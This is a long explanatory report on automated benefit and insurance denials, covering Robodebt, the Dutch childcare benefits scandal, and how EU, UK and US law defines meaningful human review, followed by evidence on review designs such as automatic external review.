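Officials had good reason to know this before the launch. In 2014 the Department of Human Services, which ran the payments, compared averaged debts with debts staff had calculated by hand. Just over 95% of the averaged debts differed from the hand-calculated ones, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report*, a guide to the findings of the royal commission into the scheme. A difference of a few dollars would count, so the figure doesn't show how large the errors were. The same year, lawyers at the Department of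 Social Services, which was responsible for welfare law, warned that averaged debts might not be consistent with the legislation. Human Services then removed the references to averaging from its proposal, and a cabinet committee approved it in March 2015.

### How the burden of proof moved

Before Robodebt, a mismatch with tax data was the start of an investigation. A compliance officer reviewed the files with the strongest signs of overpayment and often asked the recipient and the employer for more information. Under Robodebt, the department gave the recipient an income figure and left them to disprove it. If the recipient did not reply, or the department found the explanation unsatisfactory, it assumed an overpayment and demanded the money. It could then cut the person's current benefits, take their tax refunds or use debt collectors, who worked on commission.

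Some of the debts went back to the 2010–11 tax year, so a former student might have needed payslips from a café job five years earlier. The department could legally get those records from the employer, but the scheme was designed so that staff would rarely need to do so.

In a 2015 pilot of Robodebt, about 60% of recipients didn't respond to the department's attempts to contact them, far more than the budget had assumed. An investigator would probably have concluded that the letters weren't reaching people, but Robodebt's rules, like those of Michigan's MiDAS, counted a failure to respond against the recipient.

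This default also made the scheme look more accurate than it was. Human Services said about 80% of the first letters it sent in the second half of 2016 had ended in a debt, and critics called the other 20% the error rate. Both sides assumed the 80% were real debts, but the woman in the example would have been counted among them if she had lost her payslips.

In 2017 the minister, Alan Tudge, had staff carry out a manual step before the system could calculate a debt by averaging. Involving a person did not make averaging any more accurate, and the department still used it in roughly 52% to 66% of debt calculations over the next three financial years.

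### Hundreds of rulings that nobody published

People could dispute a debt at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which was independent of the department. Its first tier heard these cases in private, with only the recipient present, and did not publish its decisions. The losing side could ask for a fresh hearing at the second tier, which usually published its decisions.

On March 8, 2017, Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the first tier, ruled that averaged tax data could not prove an overpayment or create a debt in law. He had put specific legal questions to the department and invited it to the hearing, but it did not attend and sent a written submission that did not answer two of the questions. Carney ordered the department to recalculate the debt from fortnightly salary records.

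Between 2016 and 2022 the first tier made 431 decisions that questioned the legal basis for averaging, and about 114 that accepted it in the circumstances of the case, according to Kyrou, the judge who was then the tribunal's president. (Carney counts 220 rulings that held the debts invalid, as the University of Sydney (2023) reported. The larger number probably includes decisions that rejected the department's figures without ruling on the whole method.)

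About four in five of these decisions went against averaging. But 431 decisions is about one for every 900 of the 381,000 people who later qualified for refunds.

The department didn't pursue a challenge to any of the adverse decisions through to a second-tier ruling. Its own lawyers had reviewed the decisions and found no legal error. One internal recommendation in May 2018 was to drop a challenge because it would put averaging "squarely into the public arena" and could undermine the whole approach. Accepting a loss and cancelling one debt might also cost only a few thousand dollars, while a public defeat would endanger the A$4.77 billion the government had budgeted to save.

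Human Services had good reason to seek a higher ruling that would settle the question of averaging, but it avoided getting one. First-tier decisions don't bind other tribunal members, and some members had accepted averaging. The department could therefore argue for carrying on, since no agency can rewrite a national program whenever one member rules against it. It also suggested that further hearings would have been hard on recipients who had just won. The royal commission doubted that this was the real motive, and the department could have picked one test case and paid that person's costs.

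Elizabeth Bundy, who managed the department's appeals branch, told the royal commission that 400 staff could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year (The New Daily, 2023). That is about 33 a year per employee, though they had other work too. But volume can't explain what happened to Carney's ruling, because the branch had already picked it out. In May 2017 Bundy sent the department's chief counsel case summaries that included it.

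An official who reads a reversal can still see it as a problem with one file. In March 2018 Renée Leon, the department's new head, heard about another critical decision by Carney and asked, "Did we make an error?" The chief counsel said no, because the department had relied on the information available at the time. On that view, the only problem was a missing payslip, which the appeal had supplied, and the department had no need to examine the averaging.

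The Commonwealth Ombudsman could investigate the whole scheme, and began to in January 2017. Social Services officials first withheld the 2014 legal advice, then handed it over with an explanation the royal commission found dishonest. The Ombudsman's report that April did not examine whether averaging was lawful, and it included a letter from Social Services asserting that the scheme was lawful. Both departments then cited the report in their defence.

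Nine years later, the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) investigated six people whom the royal commission had referred. It found that Serena Wilson, a former deputy secretary at Social Services, had engaged in corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman. It made a similar finding against Mark Withnell, a former Human Services manager, for misleading Social Services officers in 2015. It cleared the other four. The National Anti-Corruption Commission did not refer Wilson or Withnell to prosecutors because it lacked enough admissible evidence.

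### Two lawsuits and the end of averaging

A Federal Court judgment would have been public, and the department could not have ignored it. In February 2019 a recipient, Madeleine Masterton, asked the court to review her debt, and within a week the department had recalculated it. The next month, government lawyers said in draft advice that she had good prospects of winning on averaging. The department then took five months to brief the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior legal advisers. Deanna Amato brought a second case in June, and the government tried to avoid a ruling on averaging there too.

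The Solicitor-General's opinion, which arrived on September 24, 2019, confirmed that the averaging was unlawful. The minister, Stuart Robert, learned of it five weeks later. On November 19 Robert announced that the department would stop raising debts from averaged income alone, and lawyers filed a class action the same day. The government closed the scheme altogether on June 30, 2020.

Masterton and Amato had each contested only their own debt, as hundreds of people had already done at the tribunal. Unlike the government's losses at the tribunal, a loss in either of these cases would be public.

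### Refunds, settlements and deaths

The Australian government promised to withdraw about A$1.76 billion in debts calculated by averaging income and to refund about A$751 million to 381,000 people, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). The class action settled for another A$112 million, which was paid out in 2022.

The royal commission then uncovered much more about what officials had known, and the recipients' lawyers appealed against the settlement. In 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation. The Federal Court approved the deal on June 23, 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. About 125,000 of the estimated 450,000 people the scheme affected have registered for a share, according to The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved*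 (2026).

Under a proposal in a Federal Court of Australia notice (2025), the company that funded the lawsuit would receive A$71.25 million of the compensation. That would leave an average of about A$3,200 for each person who registered. The lawyers expect to make fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027. People who chose an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028, more than eleven years after Carney's first ruling.

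The scheme also failed on its own terms. It saved an estimated A$406 million and cost A$971 million to run and unwind, a net loss of A$565 million by the royal commission's count in 2023. The second settlement adds up to A$548.5 million, including legal and administrative costs. (The New Daily puts the total cost above A$2.4 billion, but that figure appears to include the withdrawn debts, much of which nobody owed in the first place.)

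There is no reliable count of the deaths. Jenny Miller and Kath Madgwick gave evidence about their sons, Rhys Cauzzo and Jarrad Madgwick, who died by suicide after receiving Robodebt notices. The royal commission knew of a third death that appeared to have resulted from one of the scheme's letters, and was confident there had been others. Services Australia, which replaced Human Services, could not supply a number, and the commission accepted that it would be hard to collect one.

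Human Services treated the deaths much as it treated the tribunal's rulings. Its investigation of Cauzzo's case was a superficial check of whether staff had followed procedure. By July 2017 Tudge knew of at least two suicides that families had linked to the scheme, but he did not order a full review of it.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

For Dutch parents, the problem was instead that the courts agreed with the tax authority. The authority pays childcare benefit in advance, and parents cover the rest of the bill. For years, it took back the entire year's benefit if parents could not prove they had paid their full share.

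Suppose a year of childcare costs €12,000, the benefit covers €10,000, and a mother can prove that she paid €1,700 of her €2,000 share. She can account for 97.5% of the cost, so a proportionate rule would reduce her benefit by 2.5%. She would repay €250 instead of the full €10,000 that the all-or-nothing rule required.

The highest court for these disputes, a division of the Council of State, long held that the law did not allow a smaller repayment. A mother who appealed could win on every fact except the missing €300 and still owe the full amount. On October 23, 2019, the division changed its reading and allowed proportionate repayments. The Council of State later acknowledged that it had kept its strict reading for too long.

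The authority used a risk model to help choose which families to examine, and staff checked the applications it scored highest. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, which the Dutch data protection authority found to be discriminatory in 2020. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the officials who checked these files received no explanation of why the model had flagged each file. With no particular suspicion to confirm or rule out, they could only search the file for something missing. Under the all-or-nothing rule, a small gap was enough for a family to lose its entire benefit.

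Some families came under suspicion because of the model. Officials also stopped payments to whole groups of families because they suspected the childminding agency those families used. The same repayment rule applied however a family came under suspicion.

In December 2020, a parliamentary inquiry called the Dutch childcare benefits affair an unprecedented injustice and criticised the courts as well as ministers and the tax authority. The government resigned the following month. It had promised victims at least €30,000 each, but in 2025 many families were still waiting for decisions on losses above that amount.

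Appeal statistics would have been misleading in both countries. Australian recipients often won, but the department kept averaging incomes. Dutch parents lost when they challenged the repayment rule, and each ruling made the rule look more secure. An auditor who compared Dutch repayments in 2018 with the case law of the time would have found few that were wrongful, because the courts had approved the harshest part of the system.

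### How a ruling can reach other people

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended in its *Report* (2023) that the tribunal publish first-tier decisions with important legal or policy implications, and that the departments track them. The Australian Government accepted all 56 recommendations, though some only in principle. Publication would probably have helped recipients more than officials, who already had the 2014 legal advice and a summary of Carney's ruling. The next person with a debt based on averaged income could have copied Carney's reasoning, and journalists could have asked why the department was still averaging income.

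Precedent has more force because later decision-makers are expected to follow it. Australia replaced the tribunal in 2024, and Kyrou explained how the bill for its successor would handle a case like Carney's. The president could send the next averaging dispute to a senior panel, and the department would have to take part. Other members would have to consider the panel's decision in similar cases, although it would not strictly bind them. Kyrou believes this would have exposed Robodebt's illegality in 2017.

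An agency could still avoid such a ruling by settling the case on terms the recipient accepts. Kyrou concedes this, but points out that the president could also warn ministers and refer the problem to the Administrative Review Council. The bill restored the council, an oversight body that lost its funding in the 2015–16 budget, which also introduced Robodebt.

Precedent can also spread a mistake. In the Netherlands, the top court's rulings guided the lower courts, which for years made the harsh rule harder for parents to escape. Australia's reforms would have done little for these parents, because the reforms depend on the appeal body recognising the fault.

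Class actions reach people who never appealed, which in Robodebt was nearly everyone. They also put a dollar figure on the combined harm, which an agency can't dismiss as easily as one cancelled debt. But they come late, and a settlement can undervalue the harm if the agency still holds the best evidence. After the royal commission exposed what officials had known about Robodebt, the government agreed to pay additional compensation of more than four times the original A$112 million settlement.

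Ombudsmen can examine a whole system without waiting for the right appeal, and they can call a lawful rule unfair. In 2017, the Dutch ombudsman criticised the tax authority's treatment of more than 200 families and recommended compensation. The authority didn't pay at the time, because an ombudsman's recommendations aren't binding. Australia's Ombudsman relied on officials who were hiding the key document, so the royal commission proposed a legal duty on departments to help with the Ombudsman's investigations.

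The most direct remedy is to make an agency reopen similar cases once an independent body has rejected its method. Software makes this fairly easy, because the agency can search its records for every decision that used the same calculation. Australia did something close to this in 2020, when it reduced to zero every debt based wholly or partly on averaging, as the financial regulator APRA (2024) notes. It could have run the same search in 2017, when there were far fewer debts to find.

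None of the five reforms that Kyrou described would require an agency to do this. One objection is that a single ruling may be wrong, and reopening thousands of cases is expensive. A sensible rule could give the agency a fixed time either to appeal or to start reopening cases. It could also bar the agency from using the disputed method on new people until the appeal is over. Under such a rule, Human Services would have had to defend averaging in public or stop using it.

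A duty to reopen cases after a successful appeal would not have helped the Dutch families before 2019, because they were losing their appeals. They needed a review that didn't depend on winning, such as one required whenever repayments were many times larger than the sums parents failed to prove. Under that rule, the case of a mother who was €300 short and had to repay €10,000 would have led to a review.

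## What the law counts as human review

Some laws specify who must decide a case, such as a licensed doctor. A licence number is enough to prove who decided, but the doctor may still not read the file. Other laws address that problem by setting a standard for the review, such as requiring the reviewer to consider the patient's own medical history, though breaches are harder to prove. Others let people contest the result and ask for a human to look at it, which helps only the people who use that right.

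Suppose a licensed rehabilitation doctor employed by Ana's insurer spends two seconds on the software's recommendation to deny her wheelchair, then approves the denial without looking at the neurologist's letter. The doctor has full authority to overrule the software. Whether the doctor's approval counts as human review depends on where Ana lives and who runs her plan.

### Europe's restriction on solely automated decisions

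Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can give their side, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. If the decision uses health data, the organisation also needs explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

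None of this applies if a person makes the decision, so organisations have a strong reason to put someone at the end of the process. The EU's top court, the CJEU, rejected one version of that defence in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A lender had refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score but not which facts it had used or how it had weighted them. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

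The court held that the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, SCHUFA could refuse to explain the score because it had not made the decision, and the lender could not explain the score because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. UnitedHealth's defence in *Lokken*, that doctors rather than nH Predict make every denial, resembles SCHUFA's argument.

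The ruling depends on a factual finding that low scores led banks to refuse loans in almost all cases (Verfassungsblog, 2023). It is less clear how the ruling applies when the same insurer runs the software and employs the reviewer, or when reviewers examine every case carefully but nearly always agree with the software.

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined the role of human reviewers in Uber's decision to close four drivers' accounts after its software flagged them for fraud. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, Uber said two members of its risk team had made the final decision under internal rules that required them to consider other facts too. A lower court had accepted that people made the decisions. The barristers' chambers Fountain Court (2023) reported that, for three of the drivers, the appeal court found the human role was not "much more than a purely symbolic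 act".

Uber had not explained how its staff influenced these decisions, and the court saw no evidence that the staff had contacted the three drivers. Uber also had not made clear what qualifications and knowledge the staff had, according to TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling*. The other driver lost on this point because Uber had held an interview before closing the account, which made real human involvement plausible. Uber still maintains that its reviews were meaningful.

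The doctor who reviewed Ana's case is qualified, but the insurer would have to explain what the doctor contributed in two seconds without contacting Ana or her neurologist. A court that followed the Amsterdam ruling would probably treat the denial as solely automated. Her contract with the insurer would not be enough to justify it, because the decision used her health data.

A public agency could have an easier defence, because Article 22 doesn't require anyone to review a denial before it takes effect if national law authorises the automated decision and provides suitable safeguards. The CJEU said those safeguards must include measures to minimise errors and a right to human intervention afterwards, so people denied public benefits may still have a right to contest the decision.

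Adding a reviewer can also leave people with less information. In the Uber case and a linked one against Ola Cabs, another ride-hailing company, the Amsterdam court ruled that the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation only if a decision is solely automated. Metikoš (2023) criticises this in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* because software can play a crucial part in a decision that a person formally makes. Austria's data protection authority had interpreted the right more broadly in 2020.

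Where the right did apply, the companies had to disclose the factors behind their automated decisions and roughly how they weighted them, and could not withhold everything as a trade secret. Uber failed to comply fully, which led to €584,000 in penalty payments in October 2023, according to the EU agency Eurofound (2023).

### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias and override the output. A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

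Article 86 gives people a right to a clear explanation of the part a high-risk system played in a decision that significantly harmed them. This right applies even if a person made the final decision, so it partly fills the gap Metikoš identified.

The Act sets no minimum time for a review. A system that showed the date of Ana's walking test beside a working override button could meet Article 14's design requirements, even if the doctor clicked "deny" before reading the date. An organisation that gave its doctors only two seconds per case would be harder to defend, because they could not use the controls the law requires.

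The Act classes as high-risk the systems that public authorities use to decide who gets essential benefits and services, including healthcare. For private health insurance, it lists risk assessment and pricing, so a tool that only reviews claims may not be covered. The Act's definition of AI also leaves out software that only carries out rules written by people, so it would probably have excluded Robodebt.

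The high-risk duties don't apply yet because an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them (Cornelißen 2026, *Daten-Omnibus*). They will apply to listed uses such as public benefits from December 2, 2027, and to AI built into regulated products from August 2, 2028 (Barczentewicz 2026, *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*). Article 86 depends on the same high-risk list, so it may be of little use before December 2027.

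The European Commission has also proposed replacing the right in Article 22 of the GDPR with a list of cases in which automated decisions are allowed, as EDRi's *Analysis of the proposed changes to the GDPR, article by article* (2026) sets out. Automation could then be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made the same decision. Barczentewicz considers this the proposal's most useful clarification of Article 22. It would stop people arguing that automation is never necessary because staff could always do the work. EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, fears that weakening Article 22 would normalise automated decisions in areas such as public administration.

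A compromise text that EU governments discussed in May 2026 restored the "right not to be subject" wording and moved the point about necessity to the explanatory notes. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that the governments agreed on their negotiating position on October 21 and that the European Parliament should settle its own in February 2027. The existing Article 22 applies until the governments and Parliament agree on a final text.

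### Britain's test of meaningful involvement

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but on February 5, 2026 its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22. According to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, the old law banned solely automated decisions with narrow exceptions, while the new one generally allows them with safeguards. Organisations must tell people about these decisions and let them respond, ask for human intervention and contest the result. Decisions that use health data remain restricted.

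The Act also defines the key term. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in making it. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the privacy regulator, explains what this means in draft guidance, the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). Reviewers should:

- look at the relevant data before the decision takes effect
- have the discretion and authority to change it
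- have enough training to understand the system's logic and limitations

A person should review every decision, because spot checks leave some cases with no human review. The organisation should also keep a record of what the reviewer did.

Ana's doctor would fail this test by not looking at the relevant data. The nurses in Arkansas and the assessors in Australia spent much longer on each person, but they would probably fail it too, because the ICO does not consider human involvement meaningful when a person just enters data for a system that then makes the decision.

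Failing the test has different consequences in Britain and the EU. If a British agency cut someone's housing support after a two-second review and used no health data, the cut would not automatically be unlawful. But the agency would owe the person the safeguards for automated decisions, and would break the law if it withheld them because it thought its reviewer had made the decision. Ana's insurer used her health data, so it would face a stricter rule. It would need either her explicit consent or both a contractual or legal basis and a substantial public interest.

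The draft also leaves some doubt about fixed rules. It says a system is not making its own decision if it only applies a simple rule that a person has already set, and gives the example of a shop that accepts certain payment cards. Ana's insurer could argue that a 50-metre walking limit is the same kind of rule. The comparison is weak, because the software has to select which medical evidence to test against the limit. But the final guidance should settle the point, because otherwise the simplest systems, which have caused some of the worst documented harms, could fall outside the safeguards.

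The consultation closed on May 29, 2026, and final guidance was expected that summer, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. In a draft impact assessment that May, the ICO (2026) reported evidence that organisations were applying meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

### Medicare, state laws and employer plans

The United States has no general equivalent of the GDPR's Article 22. According to KFF, a health professional must review any Medicare Advantage denial based on medical necessity. Under rules and guidance from 2023 and 2024, insurers also can't decide medical necessity with software that ignores the patient's individual circumstances.

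The two-second approval would meet the first requirement, at least on paper, because a health professional approved the denial. The second is harder to judge. The insurer could argue that the software considered Ana's circumstances because it used her own walking test. Ana could reply that a two-year-old test doesn't describe her current circumstances, because her disease is getting worse. The dispute would be about what evidence the insurer considered, and the two seconds would matter mainly as proof that the doctor added nothing to it.

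Medicaid's rules for private plans require less. They require "an individual" with appropriate expertise to make the decision to deny care, but don't address AI. Many insurers have also pledged to have medical professionals review denials that involve clinical issues. Ana's doctor would appear to satisfy both the rules and the pledge.

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, goes further by barring AI tools from denying care on grounds of medical necessity. It reserves that decision for a licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, who must review and consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. Ana's doctor never looked at the neurologist's letter, so approving the denial would breach this rule even if the denial was correct.

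Other states have adopted parts of this approach. Illinois requires a "clinical peer" to make denials based on medical necessity, and Alabama requires insurers that use AI for prior authorization to base decisions on the patient's clinical history. Utah requires insurers to disclose that they use AI to review care, and Texas lets its insurance commissioner inspect automated systems at any time. KFF notes that nearly all of these laws focus on decisions about medical necessity. The laws may not cover an administrative denial, such as a finding that the plan excludes powered wheelchairs.

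State laws also don't cover most people with insurance through work. Most are in plans that the employer funds itself, and the federal Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA) generally exempts those plans from state insurance rules. If Ana had such a plan in California, SB 1120 probably wouldn't protect her.

ERISA requires a "full and fair" review, but the Labor Department hasn't explained what that means when a plan uses AI. The department sued a large claims administrator for automatically denying claims in bulk without judging medical necessity case by case. The company settled and set up a fund to compensate patients. The case suggests that the department would object to a reviewer approving a denial in two seconds, but the settlement meant that no court decided the issue.

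Public benefits have older protections, such as the *Goldberg* hearing. According to *The Algorithm Said No*, an opinion essay in The Contrarian, the Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988 also bars agencies from cutting off someone's benefits because of a data match until they have verified the match and let the person respond. HMRC's 2025 suspensions of child benefit would have broken a rule like this.

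### Colorado and the push to override state laws

Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 to give people affected by automated decisions in several sectors notice, an explanation and human review. In April 2026 the US Justice Department joined a lawsuit by one of Elon Musk's companies to strike it down. Colorado cut the law back within weeks, before any court had ruled. The Contrarian attributes this to the lawsuit and the threat of losing federal money. But Colorado had already postponed the law in 2025, so federal pressure may not have been the only reason.

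The Justice Department's involvement followed a December 2025 executive order by President Trump, which set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. An executive order can't repeal a state law, but the administration has also asked Congress to override "cumbersome" ones, arguing that differing state rules make the country less competitive. Its proposal would preserve general anti-fraud and consumer protection laws, but KFF says it is unclear whether rules on AI in health coverage would survive.

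A single national standard would be simpler for insurers and patients, and could cover the employer plans that states can't regulate. Whether patients would benefit depends on what it requires. If Congress replaced SB 1120 with a rule requiring only that a clinician approve each denial, Ana would lose her best argument in California.

### Proving that nobody read the file

| Rule | Does a two-second approval satisfy it? | Most useful evidence |
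|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | Probably not | What the doctor contributed, and how often doctors depart from the software |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 (from December 2027) | Possibly, if the system allows proper oversight | The system's design, and the time doctors get per case |
| UK test of meaningful involvement | No, under the draft guidance | The organisation's record of the review |
| Medicare Advantage: professional review | Yes, on paper | The doctor's credentials and sign-off |
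| Medicare Advantage: individual circumstances | Depends on the evidence considered | The file and the software's inputs |
| California SB 1120 | No | Which documents the doctor opened |
| ERISA | Unclear | Whether the plan evaluated each claim individually |

Ana's first problem is that she doesn't know about the two seconds. Her denial letter won't mention them, and under a law like Utah's, the insurer would notify her only that it uses AI. The insurer holds the computer logs, and in the US she might have to sue to get them. ProPublica revealed Cigna's 1.2-second average by reporting on internal documents.

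Even with the log, one quick approval could have an innocent explanation, since the doctor may have read the file that morning and returned to it only to click the button. A log of 300 approvals in ten minutes would be much harder to explain, and records showing that the doctor never opened the patients' files would be stronger evidence still. A regulator that can inspect a whole system, as in Texas, is therefore better placed to prove a breach than a patient who has only a single log entry.

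The Amsterdam ruling shows how much it matters who has to supply the evidence. The three drivers didn't have to show what Uber's staff had failed to do, and they won partly because Uber explained too little about the staff's actions. In *Kisting-Leung*, by contrast, the lack of evidence counted against three of the patients.

Patients can also rely on promises in their plan documents, as in *Kisting-Leung* and *Lokken*. But these promises are less secure than duties set by law, because an insurer could remove them from next year's documents.

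If Ana proves that the review was inadequate, she might win only a new decision, and a careful doctor could still deny her the wheelchair. A doctor could also study her file for twenty minutes, satisfy every rule in the table, and still misjudge the medical evidence. Ana would then need to appeal on the merits.

### The case against stricter rules

Stricter review takes time and money. Medicare Advantage insurers issued 4.1 million denials in 2024. If a doctor had to spend ten more minutes on each, the extra work would take about 683,000 hours, enough to occupy roughly 380 doctors full time for a year. At an assumed $150 an hour, it would cost about $100 million, which is $25 per denial or $2 for each request the insurers received. If 13.3% of the denials were wrongful, the rate in the inspector general's 2019 sample, and the extra time caught half of them, each correction would cost about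 $375.

That seems a small cost for reviewing a nursing facility stay but a large one for reviewing a $112 walker. The estimate is also low because it covers only the doctor's time. An insurer might respond to a strict rule by paying small claims without review, as Cigna often did before PxDx. That would help patients but could also raise premiums and allow more wasteful care.

The delay from human review depends partly on which decisions the rule covers. Most US rules require people to review only denials, so software can still approve requests immediately. Article 22 isn't limited to refusals, so an agency that automates approvals may also need a legal basis. A rule limited to denials keeps most of the speed, but it must also count partial approvals as denials. Otherwise an insurer could let software approve 10 of 14 requested therapy sessions without anyone checking whether the patient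 needed the other four.

Patients whose requests go to a reviewer would still wait longer. This could harm someone stuck in hospital, who might prefer a quick denial they could appeal that afternoon. A deadline would limit the wait, but unless the insurer hired more reviewers, it would also push reviewers back towards two-second approvals.

Vague standards make it hard for insurers to tell whether they are complying. An insurer can check a doctor's licence in minutes, but it may need lawyers to work out whether a review was "meaningful". To be safe, some will automate less than the law allows. A minimum review time would be clearer but easy to evade, since a doctor could leave a file open for ten minutes while doing something else.

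## Which review designs correct more errors

An agency or insurer can change who checks a denial, what the reviewer sees first, or what happens after a mistake, instead of setting a minimum review time. Few researchers have tested these designs on denials of benefits or care.

| Design | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Automatic external review | In use; comparisons between programs, but no trial |
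| Mandatory reconsideration before an appeal | In use; before-and-after figures, but no trial |
| Peer review among colleagues | One randomised trial, with food inspectors |
| Quality review of draft decisions | Tested on randomly chosen veterans' cases |
| Random audits of unappealed denials | Known to find mistakes; effect on later denials untested |
| Deciding before seeing the software's answer | Tested on another task, not on denials |
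| Automatic approval, human-only denial | In use; effect on wrongful denials untested |
| Planted test errors | Only proposed for denials |

### Automatic external review

A Medicare Advantage insurer that upholds its own denial on appeal must send the case to an independent reviewer, even if the patient doesn't ask. Neither Medicaid managed care (private plans that states pay to provide Medicaid) nor the Affordable Care Act marketplaces have this automatic step.

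KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) compares 2025 figures from the largest insurers in each market. These insurers reversed 67% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage, 47% in Medicaid managed care and 43% in the marketplaces that use HealthCare.gov.

*High Rates of Prior Authorization Denials by Some Plans* (HHS Office of Inspector General, 2023) found a wider gap in 2019. The 115 Medicaid plans it covered, which had 29.8 million members, reversed 36% of appealed denials, while Medicare Advantage insurers reversed 82%. The inspector general suggested a "sentinel effect", in which insurers examine their denials more carefully because they know an outside reviewer will see the ones they uphold.

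The outside reviewers' results fit this explanation. In Medicare Advantage, the independent reviewer overturned only 9% of the denials it received, as one would expect if insurers had already corrected most of their mistakes. Fourteen of the 37 states in the inspector general's review let Medicaid patients request an external medical review, and those reviewers overturned 46% of the denials they considered. The two rates are hard to compare, though, because the Medicare reviewer received every denial that an insurer upheld, while the Medicaid reviewers saw only cases that somebody thought worth pursuing.

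In both programs, outside reviewers overturned few denials themselves. Out of 1,000 appealed denials in Medicare Advantage, the insurer would reverse 820 and the independent reviewer would overturn about 16 of the other 180. Out of 1,000 in Medicaid, the plan would uphold 640. In states that offered an external review, patients requested one for only 5% of upheld denials, so about 32 would reach a reviewer, who would overturn about 15. If outside review explains the gap between the programs, it must work mainly by changing what insurers do before a case reaches an outside reviewer.

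Automatic review could help Medicaid patients even if insurers changed nothing. Reviewers would then see all 640 upheld denials. They would overturn 58 at Medicare Advantage's rate, almost four times the present number, or 294 at the rate for optional reviews. The estimate of 294 is probably too high, because people with weak cases tend not to ask for a review.

None of this proves that the sentinel effect exists. The programs cover different patients and treatments, and reversal rates vary just as widely within each program. In 2025, Kaiser Permanente reversed 40% of its appealed Medicare Advantage denials and Centene reversed more than 90%, although both faced the same outside review. UnitedHealth reversed 81% of appealed Medicaid denials without any automatic review. Under a single system, insurers' reversal rates for care after a hospital stay ranged from 36% to 95% depending on the type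 of facility. Centene's results fit the theory better, since it reversed only 54% of appealed denials in the marketplaces.

A change in 2027 may give researchers a better test of whether star ratings lead insurers to correct their own denials. Losing at the independent reviewer can now lower a plan's star rating. CMS will drop two appeals measures, "Plan Makes Timely Decisions about Appeals" and "Reviewing Appeals Decisions", from the 2029 ratings, which would have covered appeals in 2027, according to Reed Smith's *CMS Makes Structural Changes to Star Ratings System for Medicare Advantage*. In its *Contract Year 2027 Medicare Advantage and Part D Final Rule* (2026), CMS says it is removing 11 measures that concern administrative processes or barely distinguish one plan from another. The independent review will continue. If insurers then uphold more denials and the reviewer overturns more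 of them, the ratings had probably been leading insurers to correct some of their errors.

The cost of automatic review depends on how many denials insurers uphold. Medicare Advantage insurers upheld about 90,000 in 2024. At an assumed $300 per review, reviewing them all would cost $27 million. If reviewers still overturned 9%, that would be about $3,300 per overturned denial. A state could therefore limit automatic review to expensive treatments. But this calculation doesn't count the denials that insurers would reverse because they expect a review.

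It also leaves out what a state can learn from external reviews. One state told the inspector general that these reviews had exposed clinical criteria that often led to reversals. It said it had then raised these criteria with the plans, a step that was missing after Ana's appeal.

A large weakness of automatic review is that it starts only after someone appeals, so it may raise the success rate in the correction formula but not the appeal rate. It also hasn't made first decisions reliable. After finding how often insurers reversed nursing-facility denials, the HHS Office of Inspector General asked CMS to fix whatever was going wrong in the initial reviews.

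In 2023 the HHS Office of Inspector General asked CMS to require automatic external review in Medicaid. CMS didn't say whether it agreed, and the office still listed the recommendation as unimplemented in early 2026.

### Why 67% isn't a fall from 80.7%

Most of the difference between the 80.7% reversal rate that KFF published for 2024 and its new figure probably comes from the way KFF had to calculate the new figure, rather than from Medicare Advantage insurers becoming much stricter in 2025.

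The 80.7% figure pools appeals from all Medicare Advantage insurers and counts partial reversals. The 67% figure covers only standard (non-urgent) requests at six insurers with 69% of members. Those insurers had to publish percentages but not the number of appeals, so KFF weighted each insurer's percentage by its membership.

Suppose two insurers have equal numbers of members. One receives 100 appeals and reverses 50%, while the other receives 900 and reverses 95%. Pooling the appeals gives a reversal rate of 90.5%, but weighting by membership gives 72.5%. Kaiser resembles the first insurer. In 2024 people appealed 1.6% of its denials and it reversed 51% of those, the lowest share among the large insurers that KFF compared. Because so few of its denials are appealed, Kaiser hardly affects a pooled rate, whereas a rate weighted by membership reflects its full size.

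Insurers may also have counted appeals differently. CMS now tells them to combine all levels of appeal, including external reviews, but it appears to have added this instruction only in early 2026, so some insurers probably didn't follow it. Combining the levels would lower the Medicare Advantage figure more than the others, because only Medicare Advantage sends every upheld denial to external review. At the 2019 rates, 1,000 internal appeals would lead to 180 external reviews, and the two levels together would produce 836 reversals out of 1,180 decisions, or 71% instead of the 82% for internal appeals alone. If some insurers did combine them, the real gap between Medicare Advantage and Medicaid could be wider than 67% against 47%.

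### Mandatory reconsideration in Britain

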